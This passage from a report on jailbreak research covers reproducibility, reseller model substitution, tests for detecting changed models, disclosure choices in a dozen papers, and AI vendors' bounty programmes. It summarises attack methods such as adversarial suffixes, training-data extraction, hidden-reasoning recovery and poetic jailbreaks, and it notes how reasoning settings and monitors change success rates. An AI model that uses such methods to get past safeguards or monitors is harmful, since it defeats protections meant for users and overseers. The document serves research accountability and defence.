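A model's answers can vary even when the snapshot stays the same. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice on the same day, its answers differed 2.8% of the time for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. By comparison, 27% of its opinions changed between the two snapshots.

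### The same model name from another seller

Some researchers buy access to hosted models through a reseller, often because the provider doesn't serve their country or charges more than they can afford. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code of 187 research papers. Their search began with papers from two leading conferences in 2024, where 21 of the 92 projects that used a language-model API used at least one shadow API.

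The team then audited three popular resellers by sending the same requests to them and to the official APIs. With one published jailbreak, answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash API averaged 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness, while those from all three resellers averaged about 0.67. With another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official API. A paper that tested models through a reseller could therefore understate either the attack's effectiveness or the model's resistance to it.

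To find out which models the resellers were running, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. It did not recognise the advertised model at 11 of 24 endpoints (46%), where an endpoint is one model offered by one reseller. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4 9B, a small downloadable model. In other mismatches, the detected model was more similar to the advertised one, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

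Substitution may not explain every difference. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the jailbreak scores there were 0.23 lower than at the official API. The resellers may have used different settings or instructions, or LLMmap may have missed a substitution.

Legitimate hosts can also run the same downloadable model differently, because they choose how to compress it and which software runs it. Evertz and colleagues tested two packaged versions of CodeLlama 7B, both compressed to 4 bits per weight, in the secret-key experiment described earlier. The attacks extracted the key 15% of the time from one version and 58% from the other.

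### Statistical tests for a changed model

A tester who suspects a change or a substitution can compare two sets of answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask both sources to continue the same harmless texts many times at temperature 1, so the answers vary. They then measure how similar the answers are, for instance by the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. The distance between sources A and B is:

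distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both sources run the same model, an answer from A resembles one from B as closely as it resembles another from A, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose answers match at 60% of positions on average when they come from the same source, but at only 48% when they come from different sources. The distance is then 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.48, or 0.24. To see whether chance could produce such a distance, the tester can pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance exceeds almost all the random ones, the sources probably differ.

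Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected compression or an added watermark at a median rate (statistical power) of 77.4%. It also detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the training material was unrelated to the test prompts.

The three researchers then audited 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this tie in the paper and say they did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

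Later methods that cost less to run need more access. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates in the table by trying two of the tests on six of their own endpoints, three of which served a substituted model.

| Test | What the tester needs | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from both sources | 4.7% false alarms, 18.7% of substitutions missed |
| LLMmap | Reference answers from known models | 3% false alarms, 5% of substitutions missed |
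| Log probability tracking | An API that reveals the probabilities of tokens | Detects a single step of extra training |
| B3IT | Output text only | About one-thirtieth of the cost of alternatives |

Few services allow the third test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned the probabilities. B3IT, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), uses the near-ties that cause random variation. It looks for inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs. The paper reports running B3IT on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which checks how an API's answers rank among about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. It works only for models that the tester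 can download.

Nobody outside the provider has a trusted copy of a closed model, so a tester has to compare the model's current answers with its past ones. This is possible only if someone saved a suitable set of answers at the time of the original experiment. A test that uses only harmless prompts would miss a new classifier that blocks only harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash at the three resellers passed Model Equality Testing on mathematics problems but failed it on harmful requests.

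### The effect of one setting

Testers can get very different results from the same model on the same day. In 2026 Barton-Cooper tested one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Where possible, each model ran once with reasoning off or at the minimum, and once with it set to high. Reasoning is the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. Only an answer with a perfect score under the StrongREJECT instructions counted as a success.

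| Model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |

These differences are so large that chance is unlikely to explain any of them. If a paper doesn't report the reasoning setting, readers cannot correct for it, because reasoning lowered the success rate for some models and raised it for others.

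The reasoning setting can change how the provider's other safeguards respond. Meta's service blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak requests to Muse Spark 1.1 with reasoning at the minimum and all 179 with it on high. Barton-Cooper suspects that Meta monitors the reasoning text for signs of misuse, so more reasoning would give the monitor more text to examine. The meaning of "off" also varied between services. Some let the tester disable reasoning completely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a minimum allowance of 128 tokens. A paper therefore needs to give the exact parameter as well as the label.

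### Retirement

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that about a hundred academic papers had used it and warned that other researchers would be unable to check or build on those results. After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, so only those it accepted could still reproduce the papers.

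Providers now usually give more warning, and some snapshots last for years. Evertz and colleagues could still test the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in 2025. In late 2025, Anthropic's stated policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and Google's documentation promised two weeks' notice by email before a "latest" alias moved to a new version. Both periods are shorter than the three months between the original test and the review in the invented case.

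Intermediaries can also shut down. Gao and colleagues collected answers from the host Anyscale before it closed its endpoints in August 2024. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, four had closed by the time they wrote their paper.

Retiring a model can also leave a study incomplete. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak succeeded on all 179 requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off, but Anthropic retired the model before Barton-Cooper could run it with reasoning on.

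### What a paper must record

A later reader can interpret a result only if the paper identifies the whole system. For a hosted model, the authors need to record:

- the snapshot, and the name of the model that answered each request
- the route (official API, app, host or reseller) and any special access that the account had
- the date and time of each request
- the system prompt, temperature, limit on answer length and exact reasoning parameter
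- the number of tries allowed per request and the outcome of each
- whether each request ended in an answer, a refusal by the model, a classifier's block, a fallback or an error
- the full answers, and the judge's version and instructions
- the results of a same-day repeat, to show the random variation
- a set of answers to harmless prompts, for later comparison with the same service

None of these records contains a working attack, so authors who withhold their prompts can still publish all the records except the most dangerous answers.

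Even with a complete record of the original experiment, a later team cannot send new requests to the old system. If the experiment left out a certain setting, or a reader suspects that the attack worked only because of one unusual phrase, nobody outside the provider can run the missing test once the system is gone. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle run Claude 3.7 Sonnet again with reasoning on. To recreate the service that customers used, it would also need the classifiers and routing rules from that time.

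## What the authors of individual papers released and withheld

Authors with complete records of an experiment still have to decide whom to warn about the attack and how much of it to publish. Some have warned every provider and then printed all their prompts, while others have warned nobody and kept the prompts private. A dozen papers from 2023 to 2026 show what another team can check after each choice, but they cannot show how common each choice is.

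### Early practice, 2023 and 2024

Wei and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies acknowledged them. Their July 2023 paper describes the strongest attacks only in general terms, without the prompts, to make misuse harder while the companies dealt with the problem. Wei and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks may be inherent in existing safety training. If so, the problem might never be fixed, and the reason for withholding the prompts would remain.

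Other researchers could still test the explanation. Of the 32 requests in the smaller test set, 16 came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 from a red-teaming dataset, a collection of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Anyone with those sources could assemble a similar set and write new attacks from the description, but they could not confirm the reported success rate of over 96%, which depends on the exact prompts.

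Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, thought it important to "disclose this research in full". They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team could find them. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, the researchers expected disclosure to add little harm at first, but more as people let models act autonomously. Before publishing, they told the companies hosting the models, and they predicted that the printed examples would stop working.

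The method in "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" remained usable after the published examples stopped working. Other researchers could generate new attack strings on a downloadable model and try them on hosted ones, as Chao's team later did with GPT-4. The widely used AdvBench requests also come from this paper.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reported an attack that made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. In early August, several other people had noticed the same behaviour, and at least one had described it on Twitter, but they did not realise that the text came from training data. The embargo therefore mainly withheld the fact that the behaviour exposed training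 data.

The team also notified the developers of the downloadable models it had tested. Those developers could not repair copies that people already had, so anyone can still repeat the measurement on a model such as Pythia, whose weights and training data are both public. The ChatGPT result is harder to retest because the paper identifies the model only as gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI had three months to change the system before readers could try the attack.

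*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the final layer of a hosted model from the API's answers. The team got OpenAI's approval before doing this to OpenAI's models, worked with OpenAI to confirm that the method was effective, and then deleted the recovered weights. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

Those changes stopped outsiders from repeating the original attack, but OpenAI had the true weights and could compare them with the recovered ones. A provider cannot confirm a jailbreak's success rate as precisely, because the rate depends on how a judge scores the answers.

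### Six developers warned, everything released

Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues presented an attack called SLIP in *Break Me If You Can* (January 2026). They report disclosing it to all affected parties, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek. They also published every prompt, the complete source code, the settings and the model version identifiers, so another team can run the attack as they did without rebuilding it from the text.

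Full release also helps readers resolve inconsistencies in a paper. The main comparison gives SLIP a 98.9% success rate on DeepSeek-V3, but a later table gives 88.3% for what appears to be the same test without added defences. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so another team could run the code on a fixed copy and see which figure it gets. The authors used the official API, which may have served a slightly different system, but a ten-point gap should still be easy to investigate.

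The disclosure is harder to assess than the experiment because the paper gives no dates and reports no replies. Readers cannot tell whether the six developers had the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend or only one, or whether any developer had blocked the attack before the prompts were published. An easy fix seems unlikely, since the attack still succeeded more than half the time on average against the strongest of the four existing defences the team tried.

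### Code released, prompts withheld

In the ADVERSA study of March 2026, Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers without benefiting research as much. Researchers can request them to replicate the study. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any vendors, reasoning that the successful attacks used well-known kinds of framing and revealed no new technical vulnerability.

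This reasoning equates knowing about a type of attack with knowing a working example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI surely knew about the framings in general, but they may not have known that particular versions still worked on the models tested. In three of the four successful conversations, the attack worked at the first message. The exact prompts could have helped the companies find the weakness.

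The study's other releases weaken the case for withholding the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley lists a 70-billion-parameter model that was trained to write attacks because ordinary models often refuse to. Someone with that model and the expensive hardware needed to run it can produce new prompts of the same kind. A capable attacker may find the model more useful than the few prompts that worked.

Owiredu-Ashley also withheld two of the five test objectives, and offers summaries of them to "verified AI safety researchers" without explaining how verification works. These two objectives account for six of the 15 conversations, and none of the six ended in a jailbreak. Readers know only that one objective concerned malicious code and the other concerned violating privacy. Counting only the conversations with published objectives raises the success rate from 27% (4 of 15) to 44% (4 of 9). Both figures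 are correct, but readers cannot judge whether the hidden objectives were fair tests or requests that almost any model would refuse.

Even with the full prompts, another team could conclude little, because the study ran only one conversation for each combination of model and objective. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them. Another team would learn more by running the released code many times than by repeating the original 15 conversations.

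Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, made similar choices on a larger scale in October 2026. They report a 100% success rate on 36 models. They published their attack-generating program with its strategy library, starting prompts and judge instructions, but withheld the collection of successful attacks. They did not notify vendors before submitting the paper, and gave three reasons:

- The harmful requests came from public benchmarks that vendors already use.
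- The strategies came from published research.
- The paper does not release the full collection of attacks.

The first reason does not distinguish a request from the attack used to get it answered. A vendor may have tested its model on every request in a benchmark without seeing the attack prompts. The second conflicts with the paper's finding that the program often discovered combinations absent from its original library. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they intend to notify vendors in future when their results include previously unreported attack structures, but by their own description this study may already have met that condition.

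On the third reason, withholding the collection offers limited protection because the program is public. The program runs with a small model on a single consumer graphics card, and the authors invite practitioners to generate their own attacks with it. Withholding the collection matters more to anyone trying to check the results, for two reasons.

The first is the judge, because the program stops searching once its judge accepts an answer, and any answer accepted wrongly stays counted as a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this and say the most valuable further check would be to have an independent judge score a sample of the successes. Outsiders could easily do that if they had the saved answers, but without the answers they have to rerun the whole search on models that may have changed.

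The order of the tests also affects the results. The program stores successful attacks and reuses some of them as starting points for later requests, so its attacks on models tested late drew on earlier discoveries. A new team starts with an empty store and faces a harder task. It can compare its results most fairly with a smaller experiment in which Alotaibi and Ahmed switched off the store and limited the search to 100 rounds. The program then succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-4o-mini and 49 of 50 to Llama 3.3 70B. Alotaibi and Ahmed released the scripts and the result for each request, and Llama's weights are public, so others should be able to check this part of the study for years.

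### A public attack tried on another provider

In *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, Addagada (2026) tested a published attack, Involuntary In-Context Learning, on two of Google's Gemini models and measured success rates of 80% to 90% on a set of general harmful requests. The original study had tested the attack only on OpenAI's models, where it succeeded at most 24% of the time on GPT-5.4. The gap is large, though the two studies used different judges and requests, so the figures are not directly comparable. A private report to OpenAI alone would not have led to this finding.

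Addagada released the test program and the counts behind each percentage, but not the harmful answers. Readers can recalculate the statistics and rerun the tests but cannot rescore the original answers. Addagada partly compensated by repeating the tests on a smaller scale and having a second judge, from a different company, score the answers too. The two judges agreed on 93% of 377 verdicts.

The paper also claims a "responsible-disclosure posture" towards the affected providers but does not say whom Addagada contacted or when, so a reader cannot tell whether Google received a report. The explicit statements by Owiredu-Ashley and by Alotaibi and Ahmed that they notified nobody are more informative.

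### Release on request

Owiredu-Ashley offers the prompts on request to researchers, who can use them to check the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed offer their attacks on request to the vendors whose models they tested, along with the model versions, test dates and settings. That may help a vendor fix its model if it learns about the paper and asks, but it does not help an independent reader check the 100% figure.

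Both arrangements depend on an individual author continuing to answer messages. A request may take weeks, and the hosted model may change in the meantime. Authors could reduce both problems by depositing the prompts and answers with an institution that has published rules for access, such as a university archive or a government institute. The institution could also record how many people applied and what they found, whereas with private requests nobody else learns whether the author replied or the replication succeeded.

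### A fix that removed the evidence

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of the conflict between protecting users and preserving evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' detailed reasoning and send it to API customers only in encrypted form. The team found a way to recover the reasoning and gave the providers full technical details before publishing. It also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working.

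The paper's reproducibility statement says that, as of August 2026, the main extraction results are "no longer reproducible" because of the providers' mitigations. The team, which had run its tests in early July, published the attack details anyway, so readers can study the method but cannot repeat it on the services it was designed for. A failed attempt today would be equally consistent with a successful fix and with an error in the original work.

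Other evidence supports the paper. The attacks stopped working after the report, which suggests that the providers found something to fix, and the recovered text was about as long as the hidden reasoning the APIs had billed for. Neither fact confirms the paper's detailed counts. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from logs that people had posted publicly, and report finding 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

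An AI judge labelled these items, and the team then deleted them. Deleting them protected the people concerned but prevented anyone from checking the labels. Independent researchers cannot repeat the count, but the providers could in principle, because they can decrypt the blocks and many of the logs may still be online.

The team was right to report the attack quickly instead of first asking another group to confirm it. Independent confirmation would have produced better evidence, but every extra week would have left real passwords readable by anyone who discovered the same flaw. A short delay for an independent test would be easier to justify for an attack that exposes no private data.

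The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026 and described it on a public blog, but he said the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues could still exploit the weakness in July, so neither Green's report nor his blog post had led to an effective fix by then. Their own report included demonstrations on three companies' services and a count of exposed secrets. The providers may already have been working on a fix, but the sequence suggests that concrete evidence of harm did more than publicity to prompt them to act.

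### The withheld poems

In November 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues) reported that harmful requests written as verse often got past models' safeguards. Twenty handwritten poems had an average success rate of 62% across 25 models. The authors said the poems were too dangerous to publish, and printed only a harmless substitute. Critics objected that readers had to take a widely reported result on trust.

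The case for withholding the poems was reasonable. Anyone can paste a short poem into a chat window without code or technical skill, and 25 models from several companies would have needed fixing before the poems could be published safely. A poem is also hard to redact, because a version with the harmful parts removed no longer tests the same thing.

The critics are right about the 62%, because without the poems readers cannot tell how much of the effect came from verse in general and how much from the wording of those 20 texts. Twenty requests is also a small sample for a conclusion about a "universal" mechanism.

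The broader claim does not depend on the secret poems. The researchers also had an AI model turn 1,200 requests from a benchmark into verse, and these versions succeeded about 43% of the time. Other groups can run a similar test with their own requests and judges. If they also found that verse greatly increased the success rate, that would support the general claim without confirming the 62% figure. Attackers can learn what to try from the title alone, so the secrecy protects only the specific poems. The researchers could have answered much of the criticism by letting an independent group read the poems and score the saved answers.

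### Image generators

Jailbreak results on image generators are often harder to repeat. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) was an early automated attack on the filters that stop these systems from producing sexual or violent pictures. The authors tested it on OpenAI's hosted DALL·E 2 and on Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and they released their code. Other researchers can still run the attack on the same version of Stable Diffusion with the same filter, but they cannot recreate DALL·E 2 as it was in 2023, and OpenAI has since moved to newer image models.

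Some commercial generators have not offered a stable API. For years, customers used Midjourney by typing requests into the chat service Discord. A researcher testing such a product has no model snapshot to name in the paper and may have to enter each request by hand, which limits the size of the test.

An app may also alter the request before the image model receives it. When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, for instance, a language model rewrote users' descriptions first. An attack could then fail because the rewriting removed the harmful part, the image model ignored it, or a filter blocked the finished picture. A tester who sees only the final result cannot tell which of these happened, and a reader who tries the same prompt may get a different rewrite.

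Random variation also matters more with image generators, which typically start from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time unless the user can fix the starting point. Some services return four pictures per request. If each picture has an independent 10% chance of breaking the rules, at least one of the four will do so 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). A paper would therefore report a success rate of 34% if it counted requests, but 10% if it counted pictures.

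Authors can partly compensate by recording the date, the version shown in the app, and every picture, including the failures. But in some countries possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if a computer generated it, so researchers there cannot save such output for others to judge. For this category of failure, the most serious, outsiders may have to rely on the provider or on an organisation with legal authority to handle the material.

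### Jailbreaks from a bug bounty

Providers also hold evidence that outsiders cannot obtain. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much worse Claude models perform when a prompt includes a jailbreak. Across 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a capable model less useful to an attacker.

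Fifteen of the 28 jailbreaks came from submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty and five from expert red-teaming organisations. The paper describes each in a line or two but omits the full text to avoid enabling misuse. The other eight come from public sources, including two from Wei and colleagues and one from Zou and colleagues. The company's private tests and outside research therefore still share some attacks that researchers disclosed in 2023.

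An outside team can rerun the eight public jailbreaks on the same benchmarks of harmless questions for as long as Anthropic offers the models. It can compare its results with the paper's because Zhu and colleagues report the performance loss for each jailbreak separately and print the general instructions they combined with the attacks. Agreement on those eight would be a useful check on the method, but it would not confirm the overall averages, because the 20 private jailbreaks include many of the more elaborate ones and longer jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more in the study.

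Outsiders were never in a position to repeat the whole study. Zhu and colleagues also scored jailbroken conversations about harmful biology with Anthropic's deployed classifier, and a customer who tried to repeat that test would risk losing access. The authors work for the company whose models they tested, but their conclusion is unfavourable to it, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result. The study also used bug-bounty reports in a way that individual participants could not have, because each knows only their own submissions. The institutes that supplied some of the jailbreaks would be well placed to repeat at least that part.

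### What another team could check

The table compares the papers on language models in order of publication.

| Paper | Notice to providers | Materials released | What remains checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI and Anthropic, which acknowledged it | General descriptions, without the strongest prompts | The explanation, using new prompts |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Companies hosting the models, before publication | Full method and test requests | The method, on downloadable models |
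| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI, 90 days before publication | Full account of the attack | Results on downloadable models |
| *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024 | Affected services; OpenAI approved the test | Method, without the recovered weights | The method, but not the original attack on the changed APIs |
| *Adversarial Poetry*, 2025 | The authors said they had contacted the companies | One harmless substitute poem | The effect of verse in general, but not the 62% |
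| Kulshreshtha and colleagues, January 2026 | Six named developers; no dates | All prompts, code and model versions | Almost everything, while the models last |
| Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026 | None | Code, logs and scores; prompts on request | The scoring, and new runs on three of five objectives |
| Zhu and colleagues, May 2026 | Not applicable: Anthropic tested its own models | Short descriptions and general instructions | Results for the eight public jailbreaks |
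| Panfilov and colleagues, August 2026 | All affected providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face | Attack details, without the recovered secrets | The reasoning, but not the main results |
| Addagada, September 2026 | Claimed, without names or dates | Test program and counts, without harmful answers | The statistics, and new runs while the models last |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, October 2026 | None before submission; attacks available to vendors on request | Program and starting prompts, without the successful attacks | The smaller experiment, but not the scoring of the 36-model results |

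## Surveys of providers' reporting channels and terms

Researchers who want to warn a provider about a jailbreak need the provider to accept their report, and the provider's conditions may limit what they can publish afterwards. Few of the 264 companies in one survey explicitly invite such reports. The largest providers require researchers to agree to certain terms in return for a reward.

### A survey of 264 AI vendors

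Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compiled a list of 264 vendors from the market-research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, counting each company once even if it had several products. The vendors ranged from developers of large models to makers of chatbot apps and data-analysis software. The researchers looked for reporting policies in the standard files that websites use to publish security contacts, on the main bug-bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked each company's own site.

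One survey found that 96 vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. The 36% figure is a poor guide to providers of hosted models, because many of the vendors without a channel sell other products. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science platforms.

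The policies of 48 vendors (18%) specifically mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (kappa = 0.82), and the first author coded the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they mentioned.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
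|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the policies that mention each flaw, not of all 264 vendors. Three vendors explicitly accepted jailbreaks, which is 27% of the 11 that mentioned them but about 1% of the whole sample. If one more of the 11 had accepted them, the 27% would have been 36%.

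Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of model extraction more readily than reports of jailbreaks because extraction threatens their intellectual property. A jailbreak mostly harms other people, so the provider has less to lose. Extraction may also be easier to recognise as a security failure, since an outsider obtains something the company meant to keep secret.

Eight of the vendors that excluded AI flaws cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five cited poor reproducibility. Meta, one of the five, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Requiring consistent reproduction is a reasonable way to filter out mistaken reports, but it suits jailbreaks badly because an unreliable attack is still useful to someone who can keep trying.

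### Vendor profiles and changes over time

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors have policies that cover how to report at least some AI flaws. The 115 silent vendors accept reports in general but have not updated their policies to address AI. The 103 restrictive vendors are the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse all AI reports.

Piao and colleagues consider nine vendors, including Google and Meta, the most supportive because they describe in detail which AI flaws they want to hear about. Even these vendors may refuse jailbreak reports. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that offers no reward. A vendor whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy but had patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

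The team used archived web pages and the change logs of bounty platforms to find 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between December 2018 and August 2025. In the earliest, the travel site Tripadvisor declared its AI product out of scope. In 2020 the software company Asana said it would consider reports of prompt injection. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Most vendors first decided which products testers could examine, and later revised the rewards and the list of accepted flaws.

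Piao and colleagues presented the survey at USENIX Security 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their programmes since the period its data covers. A count of accepted and excluded flaws also describes these two companies poorly, because each excludes jailbreaks from one programme and pays for reports of them in another.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March for AI-specific problems such as prompt injection against a user's AI agent. A prompt injection attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

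OpenAI handles universal jailbreaks concerning biology through a private programme. OpenAI (2026) made this programme ongoing in July and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant in the previous round had to find one prompt that would get all five biology questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only the first to do so would earn the full reward. This is a much stricter test than an average success rate. If results were independent, a prompt that worked on each question 80% of the time would get all five answered in 33% of complete attempts (0.8⁵).

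In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty to a maximum of $172,000, including bonuses. The increase does not seem to cover jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rewards for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and mentions no change to the treatment of jailbreaks. An older version of the bounty's rules, from when OpenAI paid at most $20,000, put jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" unless they had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify.

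### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, and asks people to report them by email with enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate programme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and draws out detailed information about biological threats. The maximum was $15,000 in an earlier programme and $25,000 in the 2025 round announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

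Researchers apply to Anthropic's bounty program through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Those Anthropic accepts sign an NDA, then receive a set of harmful test questions and free access to a model alias that matches the company's latest model and current classifiers. Anthropic grades each submission against an internal rubric that covers the answers' detail and accuracy, and it alone decides which submissions qualify.

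Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one that the company has fixed, and they may not reveal the test questions, the other participants or information about the models and classifiers. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. It used 15 jailbreaks from bounty submissions in its own study of how jailbreaks affect model performance, which participants could not have published without permission.

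People outside the bounty can also report jailbreaks to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* introduces a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and mentions no application, NDA or reward. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives an email address where users can report jailbreaks of any kind.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which focus on problems such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. SpaceXAI tells people to email it about model issues.

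Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, and the other is a form for explaining why an answer is illegal in the user's country. Neither has a place to describe the method used to get the answer. Google could learn from such a report that its model had produced one dangerous answer, but not that the same jailbreak would produce hundreds more.

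The table compares the main routes for reporting a jailbreak.

| Route | Who may use it | Jailbreaks accepted | Who grades the report | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal, on biology | OpenAI | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings, under the April 2026 terms |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Public applicants | None | OpenAI | Not applicable |
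| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal, on biological threats | Anthropic, with an internal rubric | The programme's existence and their own participation |
| Anthropic's public form | Anyone | Universal, on biological threats | No grading described | No limits mentioned |
| Google's in-product tools | Users | Individual answers only | Google | No limits mentioned |
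| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | Model issues in general | No grading described | No limits mentioned |

A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for biological questions can therefore be paid for it by two companies, but both require confidentiality. Most other subjects have no standing reward. The main exception to the confidentiality requirement is an open Anthropic programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which pays nothing and requires no NDA.

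### Why providers exclude jailbreaks and require secrecy

In its older security-bounty rules, OpenAI argued that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Google has made a similar argument about its own bounty.

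OpenAI's biology programme weakens this argument. OpenAI fixed the questions, the starting point and the number of answers required, which turned an open-ended problem into a task with a clear result. Anthropic did much the same with its own question set. Both companies have shown that a bounty can cover jailbreaks if it is narrow enough. A public bounty for every kind of jailbreak would be harder to run, because the provider might have to pay for an unlimited number of minor variants and judge the harm of each answer separately.

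Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak needs to stay secret until the provider has fixed it. Keeping the test questions secret also protects the test, because participants in a later round could prepare for leaked questions. The questions might also give someone planning an attack ideas about what to ask.

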